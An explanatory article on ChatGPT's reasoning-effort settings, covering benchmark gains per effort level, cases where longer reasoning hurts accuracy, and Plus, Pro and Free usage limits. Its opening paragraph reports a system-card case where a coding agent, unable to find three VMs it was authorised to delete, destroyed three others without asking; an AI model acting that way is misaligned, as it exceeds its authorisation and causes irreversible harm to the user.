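In July, OpenAI wrote that reasoning helps its models follow its policies and resist attempts to get around them. But in the same card, it reported that as a coding agent, Sol carried out seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5 did. In one case, a user had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it ran a destructive clean-up on three others without asking. OpenAI suspected that Sol's persistence at the highest effort levels was partly responsible.

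A coding agent with access to someone's files is very different from a chat at High, so this is no reason to avoid the higher positions. But it does mean we can't assume safety improves steadily as the slider goes up, and the August card has no scores for Medium, High or Extra High that would show whether it does.

The August results also apply only to GPT-5.6. OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on 7 October and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, so subscribers whose slider now controls one of those models need the newer cards.

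## When does more reasoning give a better answer?

More reasoning helps most when the model can work out the answer in steps, from information it already has or can look up. It helps much less when the answer is a single fact that the model either knows or doesn't. On some questions it makes the answer worse.

### GPT-5.6 Sol at each effort level

Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GPT-5.6 Sol* has the most complete results, giving Sol's score on the company's Intelligence Index at every API effort value. This version of the index combines ten tests, including office work, coding, research-level physics, difficult exam questions and factual recall.

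| API effort | Score | Gain over the level below | Output tokens per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 28 | | | |
| low | 33 | 5 | 4,000 | $0.26 |
| medium | 39 | 6 | 8,000 | $0.50 |
| high | 42 | 3 | 13,000 | $0.81 |
| xhigh | 44 | 2 | 20,000 | $1.18 |
| max | 47 | 3 | 29,000 | $1.99 |

Going from low to medium added 1.5 points for every 1,000 extra tokens. Going from medium to high added 0.6, and each of the last two steps added about 0.3. The scores are rounded to whole points, so the slightly larger gain at max may not be real.

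The gains look steadier per doubling of tokens than per token. Doubling from 4,000 to 8,000 tokens added six points, and slightly more than doubling from 13,000 to 29,000 added five. Sol kept improving up to the highest setting, but each further gain of the same size took about twice as many tokens.

Dubach compared Sol's levels on an older version of the index and got scores of 51, 56, 57, 59 and 61 from low to max. The step from low to medium was again the largest. But the step from medium to high, which a Plus subscriber has to decide about, added only one point, compared with three in the newer results. The newer version includes harder tests, which may make extra reasoning more useful. Dubach called medium "the obvious bargain" but chose high for everyday work because it gave the model more room to reason on difficult tasks.

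OpenAI's own figures suggest an even flatter curve on Agents' Last Exam, a test made up of long professional tasks from 55 fields. In its July release, OpenAI reported that Sol's best score was 53.6, 13.1 points above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. At medium effort, Sol led by 11.4 points, which implies a score of about 51.9, only 1.7 points below its best. OpenAI was using this result to advertise how much Sol could do cheaply, so it had a reason to pick a test on which medium effort did well.

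All these results are for the July version of Sol. Nobody has published scores by thinking level for the version in Chat. The general pattern probably carries over, but the gains may differ in size. Most questions people ask in Chat are much easier than the tasks in these tests, so a higher level will typically improve the answers less.

### Which tasks gain most

Artificial Analysis also groups its tests by field. The table shows Sol's scores at four effort levels.

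| Field | Low | Medium | High | Max | Gain from low to max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 34 | 40 | 43 | 49 | 15 |
| Strategy and operations | 42 | 48 | 51 | 54 | 12 |
| Finance and accounting | 38 | 43 | 46 | 49 | 11 |
| Healthcare and medicine | 36 | 39 | 42 | 45 | 9 |
| Economics | 44 | 48 | 50 | 53 | 9 |
| Law | 42 | 45 | 47 | 50 | 8 |

Engineering gained the most, and it is the only field that includes the tests of physics research and terminal coding. The smaller differences between fields mean less because the fields share many tests. Finance and law use the same seven tests, so the three-point difference between them can't come from different kinds of task.

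Physics and coding problems have many steps that depend on each other, so writing out intermediate results helps the model, as with the two phone contracts.

Another advantage of code is that the model can test it. If a program crashes on line 40, the model can use the error message to find the problem, fix it and run the program again. OpenAI says in its July system card that its models learn through training to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. The company says max gives Sol more time than xhigh to explore alternatives, run checks and revise its approach.

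More reasoning helps with planning because a plan has to satisfy several conditions at once. Suppose someone is planning a day in Lisbon around a train that arrives at 11:10, a museum that closes at 5, a lunch booking across the city and a child who needs a nap. Almost any first draft will break one of these conditions. Checking the draft against each condition takes only a few hundred tokens, but a model answering quickly may not do it.

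In research, one search often shows what to search for next. To work out which of three universities has raised its fees most since 2020, the model needs a 2020 fee and a current fee for each one, and it may find four of those six numbers straight away. With more effort, it can notice that two are missing and look for them, or discover that one university changed how it reports fees.

On very long tasks, extra working time can keep improving results for hours. OpenAI tested Sol on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn real software vulnerabilities into working attacks. Sol succeeded on 24.9% of tasks with a two-hour limit and 33.7% with a six-hour limit. OpenAI varied the time limit in this test, not the effort setting.

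### Why the gains shrink

The simplest reason is that the easier problems run out. Once a model has solved every problem that takes up to 5,000 tokens of reasoning, raising the limit to 10,000 helps only with problems that take between 5,000 and 10,000.

A model can also damage a right answer while checking it. Suppose that each time it checks its work, it corrects 30% of its wrong answers but spoils 3% of its right ones. (These rates are invented, and real ones would vary with the question.) The share of right answers after a check is then:

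new accuracy = 0.97 × old accuracy + 0.30 × (1 − old accuracy)

The effect depends on how often the model was right to begin with.

| | Hard questions | Easy questions |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 50.0% | 98.0% |
| After one check | 63.5% | 95.7% |
| After two checks | 72.5% | 94.1% |
| After three checks | 78.6% | 93.0% |

On the hard questions, the first check adds 13.5 points, the second 9 and the third 6. On the easy questions, checking lowers accuracy, because there are 49 right answers it could spoil for every wrong one it could fix. Accuracy in both columns approaches 91%, where each check spoils as many answers as it corrects.

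This simplified account explains how extra reasoning can help with competition maths but hurt on a trivial question, even though the model behaves the same way on both. It also implies that a model that almost never abandons a right answer can check its work many times with little risk. A model is less likely to abandon a correct solution when a check gives a definite result, as running a program often does.

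A test can also become too easy to show gains from more reasoning. ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 100% for GPT-6.2 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. GPT-5.6 had scored 7.78% in July. No effort level can improve on a perfect score, so a flat curve of scores against effort on an old test is weak evidence of how a model would do on harder work.

### When the model keeps its earlier reasoning

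The benefit of more effort can depend on what the model remembers. ARC Prize, the organisation behind those puzzle games, tested GPT-6 Astra on them in two ways. In the first, the model could carry forward only the notes it wrote. In the second, it kept its earlier reasoning, and the software compressed long conversations to make them fit. The scores and total costs below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

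| Effort | Notes only | Cost | Earlier reasoning kept | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

When the model had only its notes, raising the effort from low to max added 45 points. When it kept its reasoning, every level scored between 96.7% and 99.9%, with the best result at high effort. Thinking harder helps more when a player forgets how the game works and has to figure it out again on every turn, because a player who remembers the rules can often just make the next move.

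Sol also did better when it could remember more. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that the same two changes gave Sol at max effort about three times the score with a sixth of the output tokens. For tasks that build on earlier work, letting the model keep that work can help more than raising the effort setting.

Surprisingly, the highest effort also cost the least in both set-ups. ARC Prize doesn't explain why, but the earlier a model infers how a game works, the fewer moves it needs, and it has to process the game again for each move. Similarly, a subscriber who gets one good answer at High may spend less time overall than one who gets a poor answer at Instant and has to send four corrections.

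This doesn't apply to a single self-contained question, where there is no earlier reasoning to keep and no later move to save.

### Facts the model does not know

Reasoning can't supply a fact that is missing from both the model and the conversation. If someone asks for the middle name of a minor 19th-century botanist and the model didn't learn it in training, the model may be able to narrow down the possibilities, but it will still be guessing after 3,000 tokens of reasoning.

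Artificial Analysis tests this kind of recall with a benchmark called *AA-Omniscience*. In an early version of the results, GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly at xhigh and 56% at high. A later version of the same results page gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 43 at xhigh and 44 at high. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which uses a revised set of questions, Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% right at its top setting and 67% one level below. For all three models, the extra effort changed the result by only one point. But these comparisons cover only the highest settings, so they don't show how much a model gains by going from no reasoning to a moderate amount.

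The overall score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining to answer carries no penalty. Longer reasoning can therefore affect the score by changing how often a model guesses. Here is an invented example with 100 questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter reasoning | 57 | 25 | 18 | 32 |
| Longer reasoning | 58 | 30 | 12 | 28 |

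After thinking for longer, the model attempts six more questions and gets one right. Its accuracy goes up by a point, but it also gives the user five more wrong answers.

In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 12 reasoning models on two sets of factual questions while varying how long each model reasoned. More reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy, and in many cases it produced more false answers. Some models began to attempt questions they had previously declined, and often got them wrong. When models gave fewer false answers, it was often because they declined to answer more questions, not because they recalled more facts.

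They also described cases of confirmation bias, in which a model guessed early and then collected reasons to support its guess. This is particularly risky for users because the final answer sounds better supported than a plain guess. The models generally did better with some reasoning than with none, but making the reasoning longer caused problems.

### Search and reasoning are different kinds of help

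A higher reasoning level can improve a factual answer by leading the model to search more, but the new information then comes from the search. To separate the two effects, a tester would have to ask the same questions at a low and a high level, each with and without search. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 50% right | 80% right |
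| High effort | 51% right | 86% right |

Here, search adds 30 points at low effort. Extra effort adds only one point without search but six with it, because the model can then compare sources and identify outdated pages. Someone who saw only the top-left and bottom-right figures might attribute the whole 36-point improvement to the slider.

OpenAI has not published such a test for Sol, but its July results show how much a tool can add on its own. On BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, Sol scored 70.6% without a tool and 83.4% when it could run Python code. On MMMU Pro, which asks questions about images, tools raised the score only from 83% to 84.6%. A tool is useful when it supplies something the model lacks, such as an exact calculation or a current price.

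In August, OpenAI said that Sol had become more reliable on facts partly by making better use of the sources it finds. A subscriber asking about this week's train strikes should therefore first ask for current sources, to make sure that ChatGPT searches. Without a search, the model at High would only reason more carefully about old information.

### When longer reasoning makes the answer worse

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema and colleagues looked for questions on which more reasoning lowers accuracy. They built four kinds of task: simple counting with irrelevant details, predictions from data with misleading patterns, logic puzzles with many conditions, and questions about AI risks, such as a model's attitude to being shut down.

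In one of the counting questions, you have an apple and an orange, and there is a 61% probability that the apple is a Red Delicious. The task is to work out how many fruits you have. The answer is two, and the percentage is irrelevant. A model that reasons for long enough may treat the percentage as relevant and start calculating with it.

The researchers varied the length of the reasoning in two ways. They instructed the models to think more or less, and they also asked each question five times without mentioning length and sorted the attempts from shortest to longest. The first method is better evidence that the length itself does harm, because in the second a model may reason for longer because it is already confused.

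Anthropic's Claude models became more distracted by irrelevant details as they reasoned for longer. OpenAI's o-series models mostly ignored the details but were more likely to mistake a simple question for a famous problem it resembled and apply that problem's solution. When predicting students' grades, models at first relied sensibly on hours of study, then gave more weight to features that had little to do with grades. Showing them a few worked examples largely corrected this.

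These questions were designed to cause failures, so the results don't show how often ordinary questions cause them. But real messages often contain irrelevant details too. People paste in whole email threads to ask about one date, or explain the history of a dispute before asking a simple legal question. Deleting the irrelevant text may help more than raising the reasoning level.

Overthinking can also waste effort without changing the answer. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen et al., 2024) describes a reasoning model that wrote 13 separate solutions to that sum. When such models reached a right answer in the paper's maths tests, their first solution was already correct more than nine times out of ten, and the later solutions mostly repeated it.

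All these papers tested models that are now at least a year old. The 2026 results above suggest that newer models handle long reasoning better, though not perfectly. Sol's index score rose at every level, so extra reasoning must have improved more answers than it spoiled. The score doesn't show how many it spoiled, since a gain of two points could mean that the model fixed two answers in every hundred and spoiled none, or that it fixed seven and spoiled five.

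The clearest exception is GPT-6 Astra on the puzzle games. With notes only, it scored 35.2% without reasoning but 17.5% at low effort. ARC Prize doesn't explain the drop. Without reasoning, the model may have worked through the games in its notes instead, making them fuller and more useful on later turns.

Scores typically level off as thinking time increases, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. On the newer Intelligence Index, Claude Opus 5 gained only one point between its two highest settings, while its output grew from 61,000 to 73,000 tokens per task.

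Dubach describes a different kind of failure in long tasks. Sol would inspect a problem, revise its plan, inspect the problem again and produce another plan instead of the change Dubach had asked for. This is one user's experience, but a test score may not capture such a failure well, because a model that eventually finishes can get full marks for work that the user gave up waiting for.

### Choosing a level

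Among the tasks for which OpenAI recommends a higher setting, the evidence is strongest for coding and for planning with several conditions. For research, the benefit depends on whether the model searches.

Writing is harder to judge. Extra reasoning can help structure a long report or keep its figures consistent, and some of Artificial Analysis' office tasks involve such documents. None of the results by effort level show that it improves a birthday message or a polite email. For short pieces, telling the model who will read them is likely to help more.

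Extra reasoning helps with a decision if the user has supplied the facts that matter. A model can compare two job offers carefully when it has the salaries, commuting times and pension terms. If it has no information that one employer is about to close the office, a higher thinking level won't supply that fact.

Srivastav's advice to start one level lower than with GPT-5.5 fits the results for Sol, which improves most with the first increases in reasoning effort. It was about the API and coding levels, but the same approach works in Chat when the user can easily tell whether an answer is right.

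| Task | Reasonable starting level | When to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Common facts, short rewrites | Instant | If the question turns out to have several steps |
| Sums, comparisons, short plans | Medium | If the answer breaks one of the conditions |
| Code, long plans, contracts | High | If a specific check fails |
| Recent or obscure facts | Medium, with search | If the sources disagree |
| Hard problems that High fails on | Extra High, where available | If the model keeps planning without finishing |

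This table is a judgement from the evidence above, and nobody has tested it on ChatGPT's slider.

Whether a small gain in accuracy is worth the wait depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose a user asks for a spreadsheet formula, and a wrong one would take ten minutes to find and fix. Assume that the model is right 90% of the time at Medium, 92% at High and 93% at Extra High. These accuracies are invented, but the waits come from the August API timings in the section on speed. A higher level is worth it when:

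gain in accuracy × cost of a mistake > extra wait

| Change | Extra wait | Gain in accuracy | Average time saved | Worth it if a mistake costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium to High | 5 seconds | 2 points | 0.02 × 600 = 12 seconds | About 4 minutes |
| High to Extra High | 35 seconds | 1 point | 0.01 × 600 = 6 seconds | About 58 minutes |

In this case, High is worth the wait but Extra High isn't. On these numbers, both steps would be worth it for the person in an earlier section who is about to resign and could lose a month's pay. The wait matters less if the user can do something else in the meantime.

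When mistakes are obvious, it can be quicker to start at a lower setting and retry at a higher one if the answer is wrong. In this example, asking at Medium takes about 16 seconds. One time in ten the formula fails and the user asks again at Extra High, which takes another 56 seconds. The average wait is 16 + 0.1 × 56, or about 22 seconds, compared with 56 for always using Extra High. This only works if the user notices the failure. A formula that returns an error is easy to spot, but a plausible misreading of a tenancy agreement isn't, so it makes sense to start at a higher setting for the agreement.

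In Work and Codex, subscribers can also change the size of the model. Raschka counted 72 combinations of model, effort, speed and product for GPT-5.6, and suggested that Luna at Extra High may be better and cheaper than Sol at Medium for coding. Artificial Analysis found in July that for every effort level of Terra, the middle model, some level of Luna or Sol either scored higher at no extra cost or matched it for less. On score and cost alone, subscribers therefore had little reason to pick Terra.

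## How does the setting affect usage limits?

OpenAI doesn't publish how many messages a Plus subscriber can send at Medium or High. From December 2026, messages at Medium and High count towards the plan's usage allowance, but messages at Instant don't. OpenAI now measures that allowance in tokens, so a High message generally uses more of it than a Medium one.

### What Plus includes in December 2026

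Until December, Chat's limits were separate from those for Work and Codex. OpenAI's *Understanding ChatGPT and Codex usage limits* announces a single allowance across ChatGPT and Codex for Plus, Pro and Business, starting that month. A subscriber who reaches the limit can wait for a reset, upgrade, or buy credits for eligible features. OpenAI doesn't say whether High in Chat is eligible.

It isn't clear how many accounts have moved to the new system. In late November, Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Paid Subscribers May Hit Usage Limits Sooner* described a test with selected Pro subscribers. On 1 December, TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’* reported that the shared allowance was already in force. But in early December, OpenAI's main guide to ChatGPT's models still said that Work and Codex had separate allowances. Subscribers can check under Settings > Usage, which OpenAI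 says shows their combined remaining usage and the reset time.

OpenAI has not published the size of the allowance. The August announcement and the release notes gave no number for Plus, and neither did OpenAI's *Pricing* page from June or a mirrored copy of the page from November. According to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Plus?*, message caps may apply, especially at busy times, and may vary with system conditions.

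Because the allowance is shared, a long coding session in the morning can leave less for High in Chat that afternoon. Plus subscribers may notice this most because they have a five-hour limit on Work and Codex as well as a weekly one. OpenAI lifted the five-hour limit in July. It returned on 25 August, according to *Bad news* (Gangwar, 2026).

The Plus user in TechRadar's headline had used a quarter of a five-hour allowance in seven minutes, a rate that would exhaust it in 28 minutes. We can infer little from this about ordinary questions at High, since a coding task can use far more tokens than a chat. OpenAI had also just corrected a mistake in how it counted GPT-6.2 usage. According to Barlow (2026), in *ChatGPT's GPT-6.2 honeymoon is over*, the correction could make subscribers reach their limits up to 40% faster. Because the two changes came within days of each other, nobody outside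 OpenAI can easily tell which one caused a particular complaint.

### From 200 messages a week to no published number

OpenAI used to publish exact caps. The table shows the ones for Plus.

| Date | Ordinary messages | Reasoning messages selected by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | 80 every 3 hours | 200 a week |
| Mid-August 2025 | 160 every 3 hours | 3,000 a week |
| Spring 2026 | 160 every 3 hours | 3,000 a week |
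| June 2026 | 160 every 3 hours | No number published |
| August to November 2026 | No number published | No number published |
| December 2026 | Instant not counted | Part of a token allowance of unpublished size |

The cap of 200 came with GPT-5 and immediately angered subscribers. Neowin's *GPT-5 upgrade sparks backlash from ChatGPT Plus users over new usage limits* quoted one who complained of "a tiny weekly limit" on the reasoning model. Neowin also wrote, incorrectly, that subscribers had previously had unlimited access to the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, even though the same subscriber's post mentioned the old daily limits.

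TechRadar's *OpenAI just gave ChatGPT Plus a massive boost* listed those earlier limits as 100 messages a week with o3, 100 a day with o4-mini-high and 300 a day with o4-mini, for a total of 2,900 reasoning messages a week. Unless OpenAI had changed these limits before it released GPT-5, it cut the total by 93% with that release, though it doubled the number available with the strongest model.

Altman responded on 10 August by promising that limits for every class of model would soon be higher than before GPT-5, according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman confirms ChatGPT Plus subscribers will have increased rate limit*. BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models* reported the new limit as 3,000 messages a week, slightly above the old total of 2,900. That is about one message every three and a half minutes, day and night.

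The cap of 3,000 lasted for months. Ejaz (2026), in *ChatGPT Plus Limits 2026*, found it still listed for GPT-5.5 Thinking in the second quarter of 2026. By June, OpenAI had dropped the number from its GPT-5.5 help page but kept the limit of 160 ordinary messages every three hours. OpenAI may have kept enforcing the 3,000 cap, so the omission isn't evidence that the limit went up or down.

### When automatic reasoning was free

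When ChatGPT switched to Thinking by itself, the answer didn't count toward either the 200 or the 3,000 cap. In August 2025, some subscribers took advantage of this by asking GPT-5 in their prompts to think longer, which Neowin called the only workaround.

Since automatic switching ended in September 2026, subscribers have had to select Medium or High themselves, and each of those answers counts toward their usage limit. Suppose someone asks 20 questions a day and ChatGPT used to switch three of them to Thinking. Those 21 answers a week, which didn't count before, would now use about a tenth of a weekly cap of 200 messages but less than 1% of a cap of 3,000.

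Forgetting to move the slider back can use up more of the allowance. If someone selects High for a contract and then asks 15 trivial questions at the same level, those questions count against the allowance, which they would not have done at Instant.

### Does a High message count more than a Medium one?

Under the old caps, the setting apparently didn't affect usage limits. OpenAI counted messages, and its June help page listed no higher count for messages sent on Extended, as High was then called. A subscriber who sent 140 reasoning messages in a week had used 140 of the 3,000 allowed at either level. The only reason to choose less effort was a shorter wait.

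The effort level affects how quickly an allowance measured in tokens is used up. In its rate card for organisations, OpenAI notes that higher effort can change the total cost even though the price per token stays the same. It hasn't published an equivalent statement for Plus, but the same reasoning should apply to any token allowance.

The table compares the two systems, using an invented allowance of one million tokens a week. The figures for a short question combine the August estimates of Sol's reasoning with a 500-token answer. The figures for a hard task come from Artificial Analysis' index.

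| | Medium | High | Extra High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages under a cap of 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Tokens for a short question | 870 | 1,240 | 3,500 |
| Short questions per million tokens | About 1,150 | About 810 | About 290 |
| Tokens for a hard task | 8,000 | 13,000 | 20,000 |
| Hard tasks per million tokens | 125 | About 77 | 50 |

High uses about 1.4 times as many tokens as Medium on the short questions and 1.6 times as many on the hard tasks. The kind of task matters much more, since one hard task at Medium uses as many tokens as nine short questions.

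These figures leave out the text the model reads, which OpenAI also counts. If a conversation already contains 10,000 tokens and each of them counts in full, a short question uses 10,870 tokens at Medium and 11,240 at High, a difference of 3%. Starting a new chat would then save far more than lowering the slider. The saving may be smaller in practice, because OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* lists caching (reusing earlier computation) among the things that affect usage.

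Work and Codex already had allowances of this kind before December. In November, OpenAI warned Business customers that a fixed number of messages was "not a reliable measure of remaining usage" for those products, and gave ranges instead. With a Standard seat, the cheaper of the two types of Business subscription, an employee could send 10 to 100 messages in five hours with GPT-5.6 Sol, or 250 to 2,000 with Luna, for tasks on their own computer.

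One message to Sol therefore uses between 1% and 10% of the five-hour allowance. An employee who sends 30 small requests and four large ones has used about 70% of the allowance and can send three more large ones. The same 34 messages to Luna would use about 3%.

Speed modes also use up the allowance faster. According to OpenAI's page on the Pro tiers, Fast mode uses it at 2.5 times the standard rate and Ultrafast at eight times. With the same model and effort level, a task that takes 2% of an allowance at standard speed would take 5% in Fast mode and 16% in Ultrafast.

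A token allowance is fairer in one respect, because a short question now uses less of it than having ChatGPT read a 300-page report. But it is much harder to plan around, because subscribers could count messages against a cap of 200 but can't know in advance how long the model will reason. OpenAI can also change how far the allowance goes without changing the plan. Android Authority reported that in July, after complaints about excessive usage, OpenAI reduced the maximum context to save tokens and made Sol more efficient, which gave users about 10% more usage. OpenAI also briefly lowered the model's reasoning effort as a test.

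### What happens at the limit

OpenAI has often given subscribers a smaller model when they reach a limit. In August 2025, Plus subscribers who had used their 3,000 messages were moved to GPT-5 Thinking mini, according to the release note reposted in time.graphics' *GPT-5 Updates* (2025). GPT-5.4 mini replaced it as the fallback in March 2026, according to PAS7 Studio's company blog. Ordinary messages also had a fallback, which from 6 July was GPT-5.5 Instant Mini. Users couldn't select this model because OpenAI left it out of the model menu.

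OpenAI's current guide says only that ChatGPT "may continue with another available model" after a user reaches a Thinking limit, and it doesn't name the model. A subscriber who suddenly gets weaker answers at High may have been switched to that model, and can check their remaining usage before blaming the level. Instant doesn't count toward the shared allowance, so it should remain available after the allowance runs out.

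The Pro position has its own limits, which depend on the plan.

| Plan | Allowance in Chat | Shared by GPT-6 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro? |
|---|---|---|
| Pro, $100 | Weekly, number not published | Yes |
| Pro, $200 | Weekly for GPT-6 Pro, daily for GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | No, but a combined daily allowance also applies |
| Business Standard | 15 messages a month | Yes |
| Business Premium | 50 messages a week | Yes |

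On plans where the two models share an allowance, switching between them doesn't give the user more messages. An employee on Business Standard who sends ten messages to GPT-6 Pro has five left for the month across both models. OpenAI says the more expensive Pro plans have higher limits for these models, but it doesn't explain how the $500 plan divides those limits.

On the $200 plan, a subscriber who reaches the weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro can select GPT-5.6 Sol and then Pro, and continue while both daily allowances last. If they do nothing, ChatGPT switches them to GPT-5.6 at Medium, which is an older model at two levels below the highest ordinary setting. Choosing GPT-6 or GPT-6.2 at Extra High would probably give better answers, if the subscriber has usage left for it. OpenAI will need a different fallback if it retires the GPT-5.6 series on 23 December, as IT之家 reported it would.

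OpenAI's page on the shared allowance doesn't mention the Pro models, so these separate limits may change as the new system reaches more accounts.

### What "unlimited" means for free users

Since August 2026, Free and Go users have had no fixed limit on everyday text chats with Luna. Before that, Go users could send 160 messages every three hours before ChatGPT switched them to a smaller model, and Free users had a lower limit that varied with demand. The Next Web's *OpenAI removes the daily limit on free ChatGPT chats* reported that the change applied to text-only messages. File uploads, image generation, voice, data analysis and other tools still have their own limits. For example, Go users can talk to ChatGPT Voice for up to three hours a day.

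A user can therefore ask Luna 300 written questions in a day but may reach a limit after uploading a few photographs. ChatGPT turns pasted text of more than 10,000 characters into an attachment, and OpenAI doesn't say whether this counts as an upload. Selecting "Show in text field" moves the text back into the message.

Luna's context window is also limited. The November copy of the pricing page lists a maximum input of about 12 pages for Instant on the free plan, so a very long conversation may not fit.

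OpenAI applies abuse safeguards to unlimited chats but hasn't published how many messages would trigger them. Its terms prohibit extracting data automatically, sharing an account's login details and reselling access. The safeguards are probably aimed at scripts that send thousands of questions rather than people who type quickly all day. On the Go plan, OpenAI may also impose temporary restrictions when demand is high.

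Use of the Think button may be limited. In its guide to the models, OpenAI promises unlimited chats under the heading "Instant limits" but gives no figure for Think. In June, Go users could send ten messages every five hours with Thinking turned on. OpenAI hasn't said whether it replaced that limit or removed it.
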